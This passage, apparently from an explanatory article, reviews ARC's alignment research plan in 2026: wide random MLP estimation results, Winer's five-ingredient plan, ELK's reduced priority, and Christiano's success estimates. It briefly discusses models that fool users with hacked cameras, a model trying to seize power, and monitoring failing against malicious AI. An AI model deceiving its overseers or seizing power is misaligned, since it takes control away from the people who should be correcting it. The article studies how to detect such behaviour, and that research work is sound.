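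ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applied cumulant propagation to simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its algorithms outperformed sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage in estimating rare outputs grew as the outputs became rarer. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms, according to its blog.

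A random network has no learned structure to explain. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. The results are good evidence that estimates without sampling can work, but they provide little evidence on whether anyone can find an explanation for a network that has learned a skill.

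### ELK in the 2026 plan

The most recent full account of the plan is Winer (2026), *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, had published it by late May 2026, and it was still the newest post on ARC's blog in late September. He writes that he doesn't speak for the whole organization. The plan is to record structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Winer lists five ingredients:

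1. Estimators that match or beat sampling for many kinds of computation.
2. Tools that identify structure during training and turn it into advice for the estimators.
3. A way to handle inputs from the real world.
4. Something to align the model to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores outputs or outcomes.
5. Optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection.

ELK isn't on the list. Winer writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't describe how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

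The documents mostly suggest that ARC is working on something it would need in order to solve ELK, rather than that it has stopped believing ELK is a common bottleneck. Winer still regards the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem that ARC's tools will have to handle. This is the SmartVault problem applied to the whole world. He wants anomaly detection partly because it might distinguish a good outcome from hacked cameras.

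In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that explanations should help to define what developers want in terms of the causes of their observations, but that ARC has spent little time on this lately because the fundamental bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. Replying to a commenter who asks about takeovers, he says an estimator could predict whether an incident would look terrible to people who investigated it. The estimate would rise sharply when a model tried to seize power, unless no investigation would uncover the takeover. Christiano thinks good answers to questions about thorough investigations would provide most of what ARC wants, but he says ARC will have to return to the causes behind observations for the remaining cases.

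Christiano is now betting that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. This is compatible with ARC's 2021 argument about how hard explaining is, because the new explanations, unlike those of 2021, don't have to make sense to people. Winer expects the estimator's advice to include every fact the model learns, even scientific facts that no human knows. If that works, the estimator would take the transistor attack into account without anyone having to explain it to the vault's owner.

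Christiano thinks the bet has less than a 50% chance of succeeding, and that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero. Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, it has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

ARC's claims about other people's methods have become milder since 2021. Christiano now gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup in case they do. He still expects monitoring to fail eventually, once people with untrustworthy AI advisers can't recognize malicious behaviour even after someone points it out, but he says nobody knows when that will be. Neither he nor Winer withdraws the 2021 counterexamples or repeats the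 claim that ELK contains most of the difficulty.
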